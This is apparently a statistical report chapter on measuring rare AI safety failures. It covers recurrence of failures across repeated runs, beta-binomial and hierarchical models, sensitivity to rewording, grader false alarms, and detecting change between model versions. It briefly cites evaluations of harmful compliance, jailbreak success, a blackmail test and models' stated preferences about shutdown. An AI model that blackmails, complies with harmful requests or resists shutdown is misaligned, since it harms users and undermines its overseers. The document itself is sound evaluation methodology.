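Suppose a tester runs 200 prompts ten times each and records 20 failures, so the base rate is about 1%. If every prompt is equally likely to fail, we would expect about one prompt (0.85 on average) to fail more than once, and in roughly four such tests out of ten, none would. Greenwood and Yule complained that doctors inferred immunity to a disease from the rarity of second attacks without working out how rare they would be by chance. A tester who sees no repeated failures and concludes that failures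 are random makes the same mistake.

The table shows three ways the 20 failures could be distributed across prompts. We estimate the recurrence rate by counting, for each failure, how many of the other nine runs of that prompt also failed. We then calculate the intraclass correlation ρ using the formula in the previous section.

| Record | Recurrence rate | ρ | Variance of counts, relative to luck alone |
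|---|---|---|---|
| Five prompts fail four times each | 0.33 | 0.33 | 4.0 |
| Three prompts fail twice, 14 fail once | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.2 |
| Twenty prompts fail once each | 0 | −0.01 | 0.9 |

The first record is overwhelming evidence that the prompts differ, but the second is ambiguous. In the second, a prompt that has failed once appears about three times as likely to fail again as an average prompt is to fail, although luck alone would produce at least three repeats about 5% of the time.

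### The beta-binomial model

Greenwood and Yule's model suits accidents that can happen at any moment. The *beta-binomial model*, which Kaur recommended for clean records, is its counterpart for a fixed number of trials. It assumes that trials of the same prompt are independent once we know the prompt's propensity. The parameters a and b of its beta distribution determine the base rate μ and the intraclass correlation:

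μ = a/(a + b) and ρ = 1/(a + b + 1)

The probability that a prompt fails k times in n trials is

P(k) = C(n, k) × B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n, and B is the beta function, which most statistical software can calculate.

The *method of moments* sets μ to the observed failure rate and chooses the ρ that reproduces the observed variance. That variance should equal the design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, times the variance that luck alone would give. In the first record, the ratio of 4.0 implies that ρ is about 0.33.

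*Maximum likelihood* uses the whole set of counts and picks the combination of μ and ρ that makes the record most probable. For the first record, this gives ρ ≈ 0.47 instead of 0.33. If ρ were 0.33, nearly half of the failing prompts should fail exactly once under the beta-binomial model, but none of them did. The two methods agree better when the propensities follow a beta distribution.

Sometimes one beta distribution is not enough. Qu, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer*, studied ensembles of 11 language-model judges that assess the same item and take a majority vote. The error rate stayed about level as ensembles grew, because on many items nearly all the judgments were right or nearly all were wrong. It would have kept falling if every judgment had the same independent chance of being correct. Qu and colleagues therefore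 combined two beta-binomial distributions, one for easy items and one for hard ones.

Their fitting method is less useful for estimating ρ within each group because, as printed, it sets a + b to the number of judgments assigned to the group. With 50 items and 11 judgments each, a + b is 550 and ρ is about 0.002, however much the items differ.

### Why a few failures barely limit ρ

Prompts that never fail help estimate the base rate, but most of the information about ρ comes from how many times each failing prompt fails. Suppose a prompt has failed at least once in ten runs. If failures are rare and ρ is zero, it almost certainly failed exactly once. If ρ is 0.5, the chance that it failed exactly once is still 34%, so one prompt with a single failure is only weak evidence against ρ = 0.5.

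The next table extends this to more failures, each on a different prompt. The middle columns compare the likelihood of two values of ρ with that of ρ = 0.

| Failures in 2,000 trials, all on different prompts | Relative likelihood of ρ = 0.1 | Relative likelihood of ρ = 0.5 | Approximate upper limit on ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
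| 20 | 0.001 | Below one in a billion | 0.02 |

With no failures, the likelihood is completely flat in ρ, because if μ is zero, every value of ρ predicts the record perfectly. This happens often when the units are models with few trials each. If their propensities average 0.1% with a coefficient of variation (CV) of √2, and each model has 100 trials, about 91% of models will have no failures. In a group of ten such models, none will fail about 40% of the time, and in those cases the tester will learn nothing about how much the models differ.

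The upper limits in the table come from the *profile likelihood*. For each value of ρ, we choose the μ that makes the record most probable. We then keep every ρ whose likelihood is at least 15% of the maximum, which usually gives a 95% interval. The more common interval, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, assumes that the likelihood is symmetric around the estimate. When the best estimate is zero, half of that interval would be below zero, but ρ can't be negative in this model. In the record with five prompts failing four times each, the profile interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8 and is lopsided around the estimate of 0.47.

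The 15% cutoff relies on plenty of data, so it is only a rough guide when there are one or three failures. A tester can check it by simulating thousands of records for each plausible combination of μ and ρ, with the same numbers of prompts and trials as the real record. The tester then keeps the combinations under which a record like the real one is not unusual.

Even with the limit of 0.02 after 20 separate failures, a prompt that has failed could still be three times as likely to fail again as an average prompt is to fail.

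### What to believe about a unit with no failures

For a model that passes 100 trials, the observed failure rate of zero is too optimistic an estimate, but giving every model the group's average rate would ignore its own record. A *hierarchical model*, in which each unit has its own propensity and all the propensities come from a shared distribution, allows a compromise called *partial pooling*. With a beta distribution, the estimate for a unit that failed k times in n trials is

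(a + k)/(a + b + n)

This is a weighted average of the unit's own failure rate and the group's. The weight on the unit's own rate is n/(a + b + n), which equals the measurement reliability.

The weight depends on how much the units differ. The following estimates all assume a base rate of 0.1% and 100 trials per model.

| CV of the propensities | Weight on own record | Estimate after no failures | Estimate after one failure |
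|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.098% | 0.12% |
| √2 | 17% | 0.083% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 72% | 0.028% | 0.75% |

One failure should hardly change our opinion of a model if the models differ little, because it was probably bad luck. But if they differ a lot, the model that failed is probably about 27 times as dangerous as one that passed.

Ten clean records can't show which row is right, because their probability is 37% under the first row, 40% under the second and 61% under the third. The tester must therefore specify a prior for the spread itself, and with so little data this prior largely determines the individual estimates. The tester should base it on earlier tests of similar systems if possible, and show how the estimates change under wider and narrower priors.

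Giving each prompt a separate prior can bias the estimated rates. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, ran adversarial prompts 25 times each on two small language models. In a test of whether the models invent JavaScript packages, the attacks succeeded 4% of the time, but separate uniform priors raised the average estimate to 7%. With a uniform prior, the estimate after k successes in 25 runs is (k + 1)/27. If the true rate were 0.1%, the estimate would average about 3.8%, nearly 40 times the true rate.

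Llewellyn and colleagues instead group prompts with similar meanings and estimate one rate per group, which gave 5% in the JavaScript test. Their model pools all the data within a group and none between groups. It still uses a uniform prior for each group, so it would overstate the rates of very rare failures unless the groups had many trials.

Pooling can reverse the direction of a result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without access to language models. Four of the 77 with access completed the main series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The ratio of their success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A hierarchical model that pooled the results from all five tasks gave a ratio of 1.32 for the same series, with an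 interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The estimate rose above 1 because the group with access did better on four of the five tasks. Neither interval rules out harm or benefit. When Hong and colleagues tried other versions of the model, the pooled estimate stayed broadly the same but the estimates for single tasks changed. The same probably holds for rare AI failures, where the average for a group of prompts will usually be more trustworthy than the estimate for one clean prompt.

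### Prompts that never fail

A *zero-inflated model* assumes that some units can't fail at all and that the others fail at some positive rate. Sometimes it is obvious why a unit can't fail. *A novel rare event approach to measure the randomness and concentration of road accidents* (2018) divides maps into tiles and notes that a tile over a river or a park will have no road accidents. Similarly, an agent can't delete files if it has no tool for changing them. Trials in which failure is impossible should usually be left out of the failure rate or reported separately.

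It is much harder to infer from the counts alone that some prompts never fail. In the opening example on shrinking correlations, a third of the prompts failed 0.3% of the time and the rest never failed. Under a beta distribution with the same base rate and CV, every prompt has some chance of failing, but the two models predict almost the same failure counts for 300 prompts with 100 trials each.

| Failures per prompt | Two-thirds never fail | Beta distribution |
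|---|---|---|
| 0 | 274 | 274 |
| 1 | 22 | 23 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 3 or more | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Reaching expected odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the true model would take about 13,000 prompts with 100 trials each, or 1.3 million trials. Running the same 300 prompts 1,000 times each would take only 300,000 trials. The zero-inflated model then predicts 205 prompts with no failures and the beta distribution predicts 173, a difference that chance would rarely obscure.

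The two models make different long-term predictions. After 10,000 trials per prompt, two-thirds of the prompts would still have no failures under the zero-inflated model, but only about 22% would under the beta distribution. No amount of testing can distinguish a prompt that never fails from one that fails once in a billion runs. For a language model, a propensity of exactly zero is hard to believe unless something outside the model prevents the failure.

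### Differences or contagion?

Repeated failures don't prove that the units differed from the start. An accident might injure or unsettle a worker, making another more likely. Statisticians call this *contagion*, and MacKenzie (1985), in *Covariate Models for Accident Data*, notes that some called lasting differences "false contagion". Greenwood and Yule analysed both explanations. They found that a formula in which people who have already had an accident are more likely to have another also fitted the shell workers' data tolerably well, but they rejected the theory behind it.

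The two explanations can produce identical records. For example, an urn could hold one red ball and 99 white ones. The tester draws one ball for each run of a prompt, and a red ball means that the run fails. The tester then puts the ball back with 50 more of the same colour. The first run has a 1% chance of failing. If it fails, the urn then holds 51 red balls out of 150, so the next run has a 34% chance of failing.

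If every prompt starts with such an urn, all the prompts are equally safe at first. Yet the number of failures in ten runs follows exactly the beta-binomial distribution with μ = 1% and ρ = 0.33. In the beta-binomial model, too, a prompt that has failed once has a 34% chance of failing next time, because the failure is evidence that the prompt was dangerous all along. Each sequence of passes and failures has the same probability under both explanations, so looking for streaks won't help distinguish them.

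*Non-random patterns in the co-occurrence and accumulation of adverse life events* (2026) compared the two explanations using data on people's misfortunes from two national surveys. Each additional misfortune in one year was associated with a rate about 17% higher the next year. Over 20 years, a model with lasting differences fitted much better than a model of pure chance, but a self-reinforcing urn model fitted best. This supports contagion, but the comparison depends on the shape each model assumes, because a suitable distribution of lasting differences can match a simple urn exactly, as the example above shows.

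AI testers can reset the unit, which accident researchers can't do. Fresh sessions in a clean environment stop contagion through conversations, stored memories and files, but lasting differences between prompts remain. Suppose five prompts each failed in four of ten runs that shared an environment, and the tester reruns each prompt ten times, with a clean environment for every run. If the prompts differ as the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.33 assumes, we expect about 17 failures in the 50 new runs. If the earlier failures came from contagion, as in the urn model, each new run starts with a 1% chance of failure, and we expect 0.5 failures.

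A low count in the second period might have another cause, such as a server fault that has since been repaired. Accident researchers similarly considered whether people go through spells of higher risk. In Milosevic and Vucinic's *Statistical study tram driver accidents* (1975), the correlation between drivers' accident counts in two periods fell as the gap between the periods grew, but it remained significant. This suggests both temporary and lasting differences between drivers.

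The tester can tell contagion from a temporary fault by running each prompt in both a shared and a clean environment on the same day, in random order. A server fault should affect runs in both environments, while contagion should raise the failure rate only in the shared one.

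## Do failures return on the same prompt, and do they survive rewording?

A failure often returns when the tester repeats the prompt, at least in small models that fail often enough to measure. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave four models 876 harmful requests from the public collections AdvBench and HarmBench. The models are small by current standards, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model answered each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

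| Model | Prompts whose label changed in 20 runs | In five runs at temperature 0 | In five runs at temperature 1 | Share of responses that refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% | 92.5% |

Between 18% and 28% of the prompts changed label at least once, but a change of label doesn't always mean that the model gave a harmful answer. Qwen 3 had the most prompts that changed label, yet only about 1% of its responses complied fully, so most of its changes were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of prompts that changed label across the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

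The share of prompts that change label also grows with the number of runs. A prompt with a 1% chance of failing on each run has an 18% chance of failing at least once in 20 runs and a 63% chance in 100 runs. Studies that use different numbers of runs will therefore report different shares for the same model.

We can estimate the recurrence rate from Larsen's totals if we count only full compliance as failure. Of the 3,504 combinations of a prompt and a model, 454 produced at least one compliant response. Those 454 produced roughly 4,300 in total, an average of 9.6 out of 20 runs. So if we pick one of these failures at random, we should expect at least 45% of the other 19 runs with the same prompt and model to have failed too, compared with about 6% of all runs. This implies an intraclass correlation ρ of at least 0.4.

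Many of these repeated failures are on requests where it's debatable what counts as a failure. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that the 112 that asked for copyrighted text had a compliance rate of 45.9%. If that figure is for Llama 3.1 8B, the model Larsen analysed in most detail, these prompts account for almost all of the cases where it fully complied. The 15 prompts about self-harm, where safety training gives clearer guidance, almost always got the same label.

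### The Safety Stability Index

Larsen summarises each prompt's consistency with a *Safety Stability Index*:

index = (number of runs with the most common label) / (number of runs)

With three labels, the score can range from 1/3 to 1. A prompt scores 1 if the model refuses it in all 20 runs or complies with it in all 20. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if it scores below 0.8. The four models averaged between 0.938 and 0.965, and 7% to 12% of prompts were unstable, depending on the model.

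The index is a sensible way to find prompts where a model's behavior varies, but a poor way to find rare failures. A prompt that fails once in 20 runs scores 0.95, and one that fails four times scores 0.80, so both count as stable. The index also can't show whether rare failures recur on the same prompts. If 0.1% of all runs fail, the average index is about 0.999 when every prompt is equally likely to fail, and 1 when one prompt in a thousand always fails and the rest never do.

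Larsen also reports that prompts with higher compliance rates had lower stability in all four models, with rank correlations from −0.47 to −0.70, and concludes that models are less consistent on borderline requests. That may well be true, but the correlation largely follows from how the stability index is defined. With only two labels, the index for a prompt that fails less than half the time is exactly 1 minus its failure rate.

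The same problem affects Larsen's advice on the number of runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the most common label of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time, and the most common label of three runs did so 95.1% of the time. Larsen therefore recommends at least three runs per prompt. But if the model fails on a prompt once in 20 runs, the most common label is "refusal", so a run that reveals the failure counts as a mistake. With a 5% chance of failure per run, three runs would show no failure 86% of the time.

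### A hundred runs of each prompt

Running each prompt more times makes rare failures easier to see, but it doesn't change the average failure rate a tester should expect. This matters for interpreting the results in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026). Broadwater ran 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a collection based on the risk categories in regulations and company policies, three times each at temperature 0. GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3N E4B got similar safety scores, 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. When Broadwater ran the same prompts 100 times each at the same temperature, GPT-OSS failed in 7.8% of runs and Gemma in 19.5%.

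Broadwater concludes that the short test hid a 2.5-fold difference between the models. The extra runs alone can't explain this, because three runs and 100 runs of the same prompts estimate the same average. Under the paper's scoring rule, a safe response earns 1 point, a response without an explicit refusal earns 0.5, and anything else earns 0. This rule gives average scores of 0.924 for GPT-OSS and 0.876 for Gemma when applied to the labels from the long test. With three runs per prompt, chance could plausibly move Gemma's score by about 0.03, but not by 0.10. The two tests must also have differed in some other way, probably in how the responses were scored.

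The definition of failure changes the comparison much more than chance does.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content, or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish, a nuisance that poses a different risk from harmful instructions. Its failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at temperature 0.8, while the rates for the other three models, including GPT-4o, stayed roughly level.

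Broadwater also found that, for every model, fewer prompts passed every run in the long test than in the short one. We should expect this even if nothing else differed, since each extra run is another chance to fail. It's still useful to know which prompts fail occasionally, and three runs are too few to identify them.

Broadwater predicts failures in use by treating every response as an independent trial and multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries, which gives about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma. This estimate is correct on average if users send the 90 tested prompts equally often, even if failures cluster on certain prompts. It is much less certain for new prompts. If the correlation between runs of the same prompt (ρ) is 0.4, as Larsen's data suggest for other small models, 9,000 runs of 90 prompts provide only as much information as about 220 independent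 trials. Broadwater acknowledges that correlated responses would make the uncertainty estimates too small, and accounts for clustering when comparing temperatures by resampling whole prompts.

### Does the failure belong to the request or the wording?

To find out whether a failure survives rewording, a tester has to try several wordings and run each one more than once. Suppose a request fails half the time under every wording. If the tester runs two wordings once each, the results will differ half the time, and it will look as if the wording mattered.

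With repeated runs of several wordings, the tester can calculate two recurrence rates. R_same is the probability that a failure recurs when the tester repeats the exact wording. R_new is the probability that the same request fails again in a different wording. With a base rate of μ, the share of the lasting differences that belongs to the request is

(R_new − μ) / (R_same − μ)

Suppose μ is 1%, R_same is 40% and R_new is 8%. Then the share is 0.07/0.39, or 18%, and the other 82% is specific to particular wordings. Fixing only the wordings that failed would leave other dangerous wordings in place, because a new wording of a failed request is still eight times as likely to fail as an average prompt.

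*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) introduced ParaGuard, a set of about 10,000 prompts grouped into paraphrases with the same intent, and found that models sometimes accepted one phrasing but refused a close paraphrase. A model's overall rate of false refusals could hide this inconsistency. False refusals come from too much caution, which is the opposite of the failures that concern us here. The result suggests that the boundary between answering and refusing is uneven, but it doesn't measure how often a harmful answer disappears when someone rewords the request.

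Larger changes of format can shift scores substantially, even for leading models. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models the same test items as multiple-choice and as open-ended questions. Models scored 4.8 percentage points better on the open-ended versions in a test of social bias, and 19.6 points better in a test of sycophancy. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so Gringras attributes the gap to the whole measurement procedure rather than to a change in how safe the models are.

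A model can also be very consistent across repeated runs and still give unrelated results in another format, which repeating the first format can't reveal. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked 25 models to describe their own behaviour, such as how often they refuse ambiguous requests. Each model answered every item 30 times, and the scores correlated at 0.965 or more across runs. But Contreras also ranked the models by their answers to direct statements and by their choices in short scenarios about the same tendencies, and these rankings had an average correlation of −0.07.

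### Splitting the variance among several causes

*Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, extends measurement reliability to tests in which several things vary at once. It divides measurement error by source, so a tester can see whether a result would hold with a new set of questions, a new format or a new run.

Gringras applied it to models' safety scores on four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) covering bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusal. The models answered in four set-ups. In the simplest, they received the question directly. In another, they could reason in steps and use simple tools. In a third, a second copy of the model criticised the answer. The last, called map-reduce, split each question into parts for separate copies of the model to answer, then combined the results.

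A model's score in one benchmark and set-up depends partly on how safe the model is in general. It also depends on *interactions*, which arise when a model does unusually well or badly on a particular benchmark or in a particular set-up. Map-reduce, for example, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy benchmark by 16.8 points but raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8 points. Anyone who wants to rank models by their general safety has to treat such interactions as error. With b benchmarks and s set-ups, the *generalizability coefficient* is

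G = V_model / (V_model + V_model×benchmark/b + V_model×set-up/s + V_rest/(b × s))

where each V is a variance. Like reliability, G runs from 0 to 1. A G of 1 would mean that models keep their relative positions whichever benchmarks and set-ups the tester picks. The differences in difficulty between benchmarks don't appear in the formula, because a hard benchmark lowers every model's score.

Gringras estimated G at 0.251. The variance between models was about 0.0007, a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points in general safety. The error terms added up to about 0.002, a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so models' averages varied more with the choice of benchmarks and set-ups than with real differences between the models. The largest source of error was the interaction between models and benchmarks. Gringras calculates that 12 benchmarks and eight set-ups would raise G to 0.51.

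#### Five models are too few

The 95% interval for G runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so the scores could be anywhere from useless to very good for ranking models. The interval is this wide because G depends partly on how much models differ, which the study estimated from only five models. Most of the 60,112 scored responses only make each model's score more precise. Gringras also tested a sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro, but left it out of this calculation because an older Gemini model had answered the sycophancy questions in its place.

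Even if we measured five models perfectly and their scores followed a bell curve, the 95% interval for the variance between models would run from about 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate. Gringras calculated the interval for G by repeatedly drawing five models at random, with replacement, from the original five and recalculating G each time. Any given model is missing from about a third of these draws. If one model accounts for most of the differences, G falls sharply in the draws without it.

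Reasonable changes to the analysis also change the estimate a lot. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, falls to 0.00 if Gringras keeps the data that the study excluded, and is 0.37 with a method that can use all six models. In each case the interval includes zero. Gringras uses the result to argue against basing a release decision on a single combined score. It's a good reason for that, but it doesn't prove that safety scores are unreliable.

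Each model answered each item only once in each set-up, so these data can't show whether failures recur. Differences between models, benchmarks and set-ups leave about 78% of the variance in individual outcomes unexplained. This remainder includes both lasting differences between items and luck on a single run, and only repeated runs could separate them.

#### Repeated runs within one format

In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) included repeated runs but studied preferences rather than failures. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations. The questions came in five formats, and each model answered five times per format. Three models, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave too few usable answers, so the main analysis covers only the other five, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

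Hung found that 87.6% of the variance that distinguishes one model's preferences from another's changed with the format. In 200 simulated datasets with no format effect, this share never exceeded 44%. Closely related formats gave similar results. Asking a model to choose between two outcomes and asking it to predict its own choice produced scores that correlated at 0.99. But scores from the direct choice correlated at only 0.01 and −0.29 with those from two formats that asked how much of an outcome the model would accept in exchange for points. A tester who tries only close paraphrases may therefore overestimate how well a result will survive a bigger change.

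In Hung's study, G was 0.348 with five formats and five runs per format. Ten runs per format would raise it only to 0.378, and by the same formula even unlimited runs would raise it only to about 0.42. Ten formats with five runs each would raise it to 0.516. These numbers come from only five models and may be quite different for failures. The principle still applies, though, because repeated runs average out random variation between runs but don't reduce the effect of the format.

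### When the grader is wrong

So far we have assumed that the recorded failures are real. Suppose a system fails in 0.1% of runs, and the grader catches every failure but also flags 0.5% of harmless runs. In 100,000 runs, the grader would flag about 100 real failures and 500 harmless runs, so about five out of six recorded failures would be false.

False alarms affect the recurrence rate differently depending on whether they are random or tied to particular prompts. In both cases below, the real base rate is 0.1% and the recorded base rate is 0.6%.

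| Real failures | False alarms | Real recurrence rate | Recorded recurrence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt in 500 fails half the time | Random, on 0.5% of harmless runs | 50% | 9% |
| Every prompt fails 0.1% of the time | On every run of one prompt in 200 | 0.1% | 83% |

Random grading errors make recurrence look lower than it is, because they mark failures on prompts that will pass next time. If the grader instead makes the same mistake whenever a prompt is repeated, the false failures look like recurrence. Missed failures have a milder effect. If a grader misses 20% of real failures at random and makes no other errors, the recorded recurrence rate is 80% of the real one.

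#### Regrading and rerunning

A tester can separate the grader's errors from the system's behaviour by regrading the same transcript and, separately, rerunning the prompt. Regrading holds the behaviour fixed, so any change of label must come from the grader. Rerunning produces new behaviour as well as a new label. A careful human reader can then check whether the flag was right.

| Cause of the first flag | Grade the same transcript again | Ask a careful human | Rerun the prompt |
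|---|---|---|---|
| Random grader error | Flag usually disappears | No failure | Flag rarely returns |
| Grader error tied to the prompt | Flag returns | No failure | Flag returns |
| Failure that rarely recurs | Flag returns | Failure | Flag rarely returns |
| Failure that often recurs | Flag returns | Failure | Flag often returns |

If a grader always misreads the responses to a prompt as failures, they will look like a recurring failure even after regrading the responses or rerunning the prompt. Only the human reader, or another grader with different weaknesses, can tell the two apart.

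Larsen's data show how often the grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labels identical text differently. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text in all five runs for 643 of the 876 prompts, and Haiku's labels differed on only one of these. Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical text for just 154 prompts, probably because of small differences in how the hardware does arithmetic, and Haiku's labels differed on nine of them. So the grader alone caused the label changes on at least nine of the 81 prompts where Qwen 2.5's label changed at temperature 0.

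Across all temperatures, the grader disagreed with itself on 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama responses and 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen 2.5 responses. If every label is equally likely to differ from the one the grader usually gives that response, the chance is about 0.2% for Llama and 1.8% for Qwen 2.5. Some of these changes are only between refusal and partial compliance. Still, errors of this size hardly matter when 6% of responses comply, but they could outnumber the real failures when the failure rate is 0.1%. Larsen ran the grader at its default temperature of 1. A lower setting would probably have made it more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate.

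#### Two graders

Larsen also used Llama 3.1 70B as a second grader for the responses from two of the models. The graders agreed on 89.1% of 35,005 responses, with a kappa of 0.62, which Larsen describes as substantial agreement. They agreed much less about failures. Claude labelled 2,915 responses as full compliance and Llama labelled 1,955, but only 1,417 were the same responses, so positive agreement was 0.58. Llama labelled 940 of Claude's 2,915 as full refusals. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both graders agreed, the share of prompts that changed label fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This drop doesn't measure grader error alone, because the responses the graders disagree about may be the ones where the model's behaviour really does vary.

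The share of prompts that ever fail is especially vulnerable to false alarms. With a random false-alarm rate of 0.5%, a prompt that never truly fails has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 runs. In an example from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered 50 harmful requests 100 times each. Depending on which of three automatic graders scored the answers, 50%, 80% or 100% of the requests succeeded at least once. Manual inspection put the figure at about 42%.

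#### Why asking the same grader again helps so little

If grading errors were independent, regrading would be an easy solution. In the example with a 0.1% failure rate, a flagged transcript has a 17% chance of containing a real failure. A second flag from an independent grading would raise that to 98%.

Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, found that repeated gradings of the same item are far from independent. They had seven models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judge ten times per item whether an answer to a reasoning question matched a reference answer. They used human labels as the truth. On a benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between gradings of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93, even after they separated right answers from wrong ones. Ten gradings therefore carried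 as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The correlation had no apparent relation to model size.

Suppose our grader's false alarms have a correlation of 0.7. A second flag then raises the chance of a real failure from 17% to only 22%. If the chance of a false alarm varies between transcripts according to a beta distribution, ten flags in a row raise the chance of a real failure to just 37%.

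Zhang and Martinez propose a statistical model that allows for this. It assumes that each item belongs to one of two groups, which for our purpose are transcripts with and without a real failure. Within each group, the chance of a flag varies from one transcript to another according to a beta distribution. If a grader flags a transcript k times in N gradings, then

P(k) = θ × BB(k; 1 − m, ρ) + (1 − θ) × BB(k; f, ρ)

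where θ is the real failure rate, m is the share of failures that the grader misses, f is the false-alarm rate, and BB is the beta-binomial distribution with the given mean and correlation ρ. The model generally needs at least five gradings per transcript, because with fewer, different combinations of values can explain the counts equally well.

On the balanced benchmark, the model's 95% intervals for the false-alarm rate contained the value from the human labels in 19 of 21 tests. A simpler model that assumed independent gradings failed all 21 tests and another 21 on a harder benchmark. It treated unanimous gradings as a sign that the grader was almost always right.

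The beta-binomial model is unlikely to be enough on its own for a study of rare failures. About half the items in one benchmark and a quarter in the other were correct answers, so the model had plenty of examples of both correct and incorrect answers. Zhang and Martinez sampled 250 items in all, but at a failure rate of 0.1%, 250 transcripts would contain no real failure 78% of the time.

#### Errors that look like a property of the system

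Some grading rules produce errors that recur on the same prompt. Broadwater's grader had to mark every response to a harmful request as a failure unless the response explicitly refused, even if it contained nothing harmful. A prompt that usually draws a safe but indirect answer would therefore fail repeatedly. Of Gemma's responses, 14.1% received this label, and Broadwater recommends that testers check a larger sample of such borderline cases.

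Scoring errors can also be specific to one model. On the bias test, Llama 4 Maverick tended to discuss several options before giving its final answer. When Gringras changed the scoring program to read the last answer, the model's score rose from 76.7% to 93.0%. The failures this change removed would have recurred reliably and looked like a lasting difference between Llama 4 and the other models.

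Checking with a second language model is better than running the first one again, but the two may share some of the same errors. In Contreras's study, 151 people and three leading models rated how other models behaved. The models' ratings of wordiness correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. If all the judges equate length with wordiness, their agreement won't reveal the error.

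Subtracting the estimated false alarms from the flagged runs doesn't work well for rare failures either. If the grader flags 0.6% of runs and we believe its false-alarm rate is 0.5%, the real failure rate is about 0.1%. But if the false-alarm rate is actually 0.4%, the real failure rate is about 0.2%, and if it is 0.6%, there may be no real failures. To know the false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points, a tester would need careful human labels for about 20,000 harmless transcripts. Having people read the 600 or so transcripts that the grader flags in 100,000 runs takes less work, but they would miss any failures the grader didn't flag. A small random sample of the unflagged transcripts probably wouldn't contain any of those failures.

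### From small models to frontier models

Larsen cautions that larger models may behave differently, and the failure rates of small models shouldn't be applied to frontier systems. The recurrence rate of at least 45% may not carry over either. Developers can more easily find and train away failures that recur, so a heavily tested model may be left mainly with failures that rarely recur. This is plausible, but checking it would require running a frontier model many times on each prompt and counting the failures per prompt.

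The repeated runs of recent models described earlier don't settle the question. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never failed in Blandfort and Pawar's blackmail evaluation, so their recurrence rates are undefined, and Mythos 5's failures in the AISI network tests were not independent of one another.

The evidence that format matters applies more directly because Gringras tested leading models from early 2026 and Hung's main analysis included GPT-5.6 Sol. Sensitivity to format therefore isn't limited to small models. But neither study measured rare, severe failures, which could depend on wording more or less than sycophancy and stated preferences do.

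Grader error matters more as models get safer. If a grader wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable responses as failures, about 7% of recorded failures are false when the real failure rate is 6%, as in Larsen's study. At a real rate of 0.1%, 83% are false, and at 0.01%, 98% are. A grader accurate enough for small models could therefore be almost useless for measuring whether a frontier model's failures recur.

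## How can a change between dates or model versions be detected?

Suppose a system passes 1,000 independent trials in March and fails five out of 1,000 in June, with an accurate grader both times. *Fisher's exact test* gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the failure rate had stayed the same. Each of the five failures would then have been equally likely to occur in either month. The chance that all five fall in June is about 1 in 32, and the chance that all five fall in the same month is about 1 in 16. This second figure is the two-sided *p-value*, about 0.06, which is slightly above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Six failures in June instead of five would lower it to about 0.03, below the cutoff.

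The cutoff rises quickly if there were any failures in March. With one failure in March, a significant difference requires eight in June, and with two it requires ten. A tester who only wants to know whether the system got worse can use the one-sided p-value, which is half as large here, but has to decide that before seeing the results.

Comparisons this small miss most real changes. If the rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, two rounds of 1,000 trials would give a significant result less than 1% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂, the usual formula for the number of trials per version is

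n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 7.85 comes from the 5% cutoff and the 80% chance of detection.

| Change in failure rate | Trials needed per version |
|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1,100 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |
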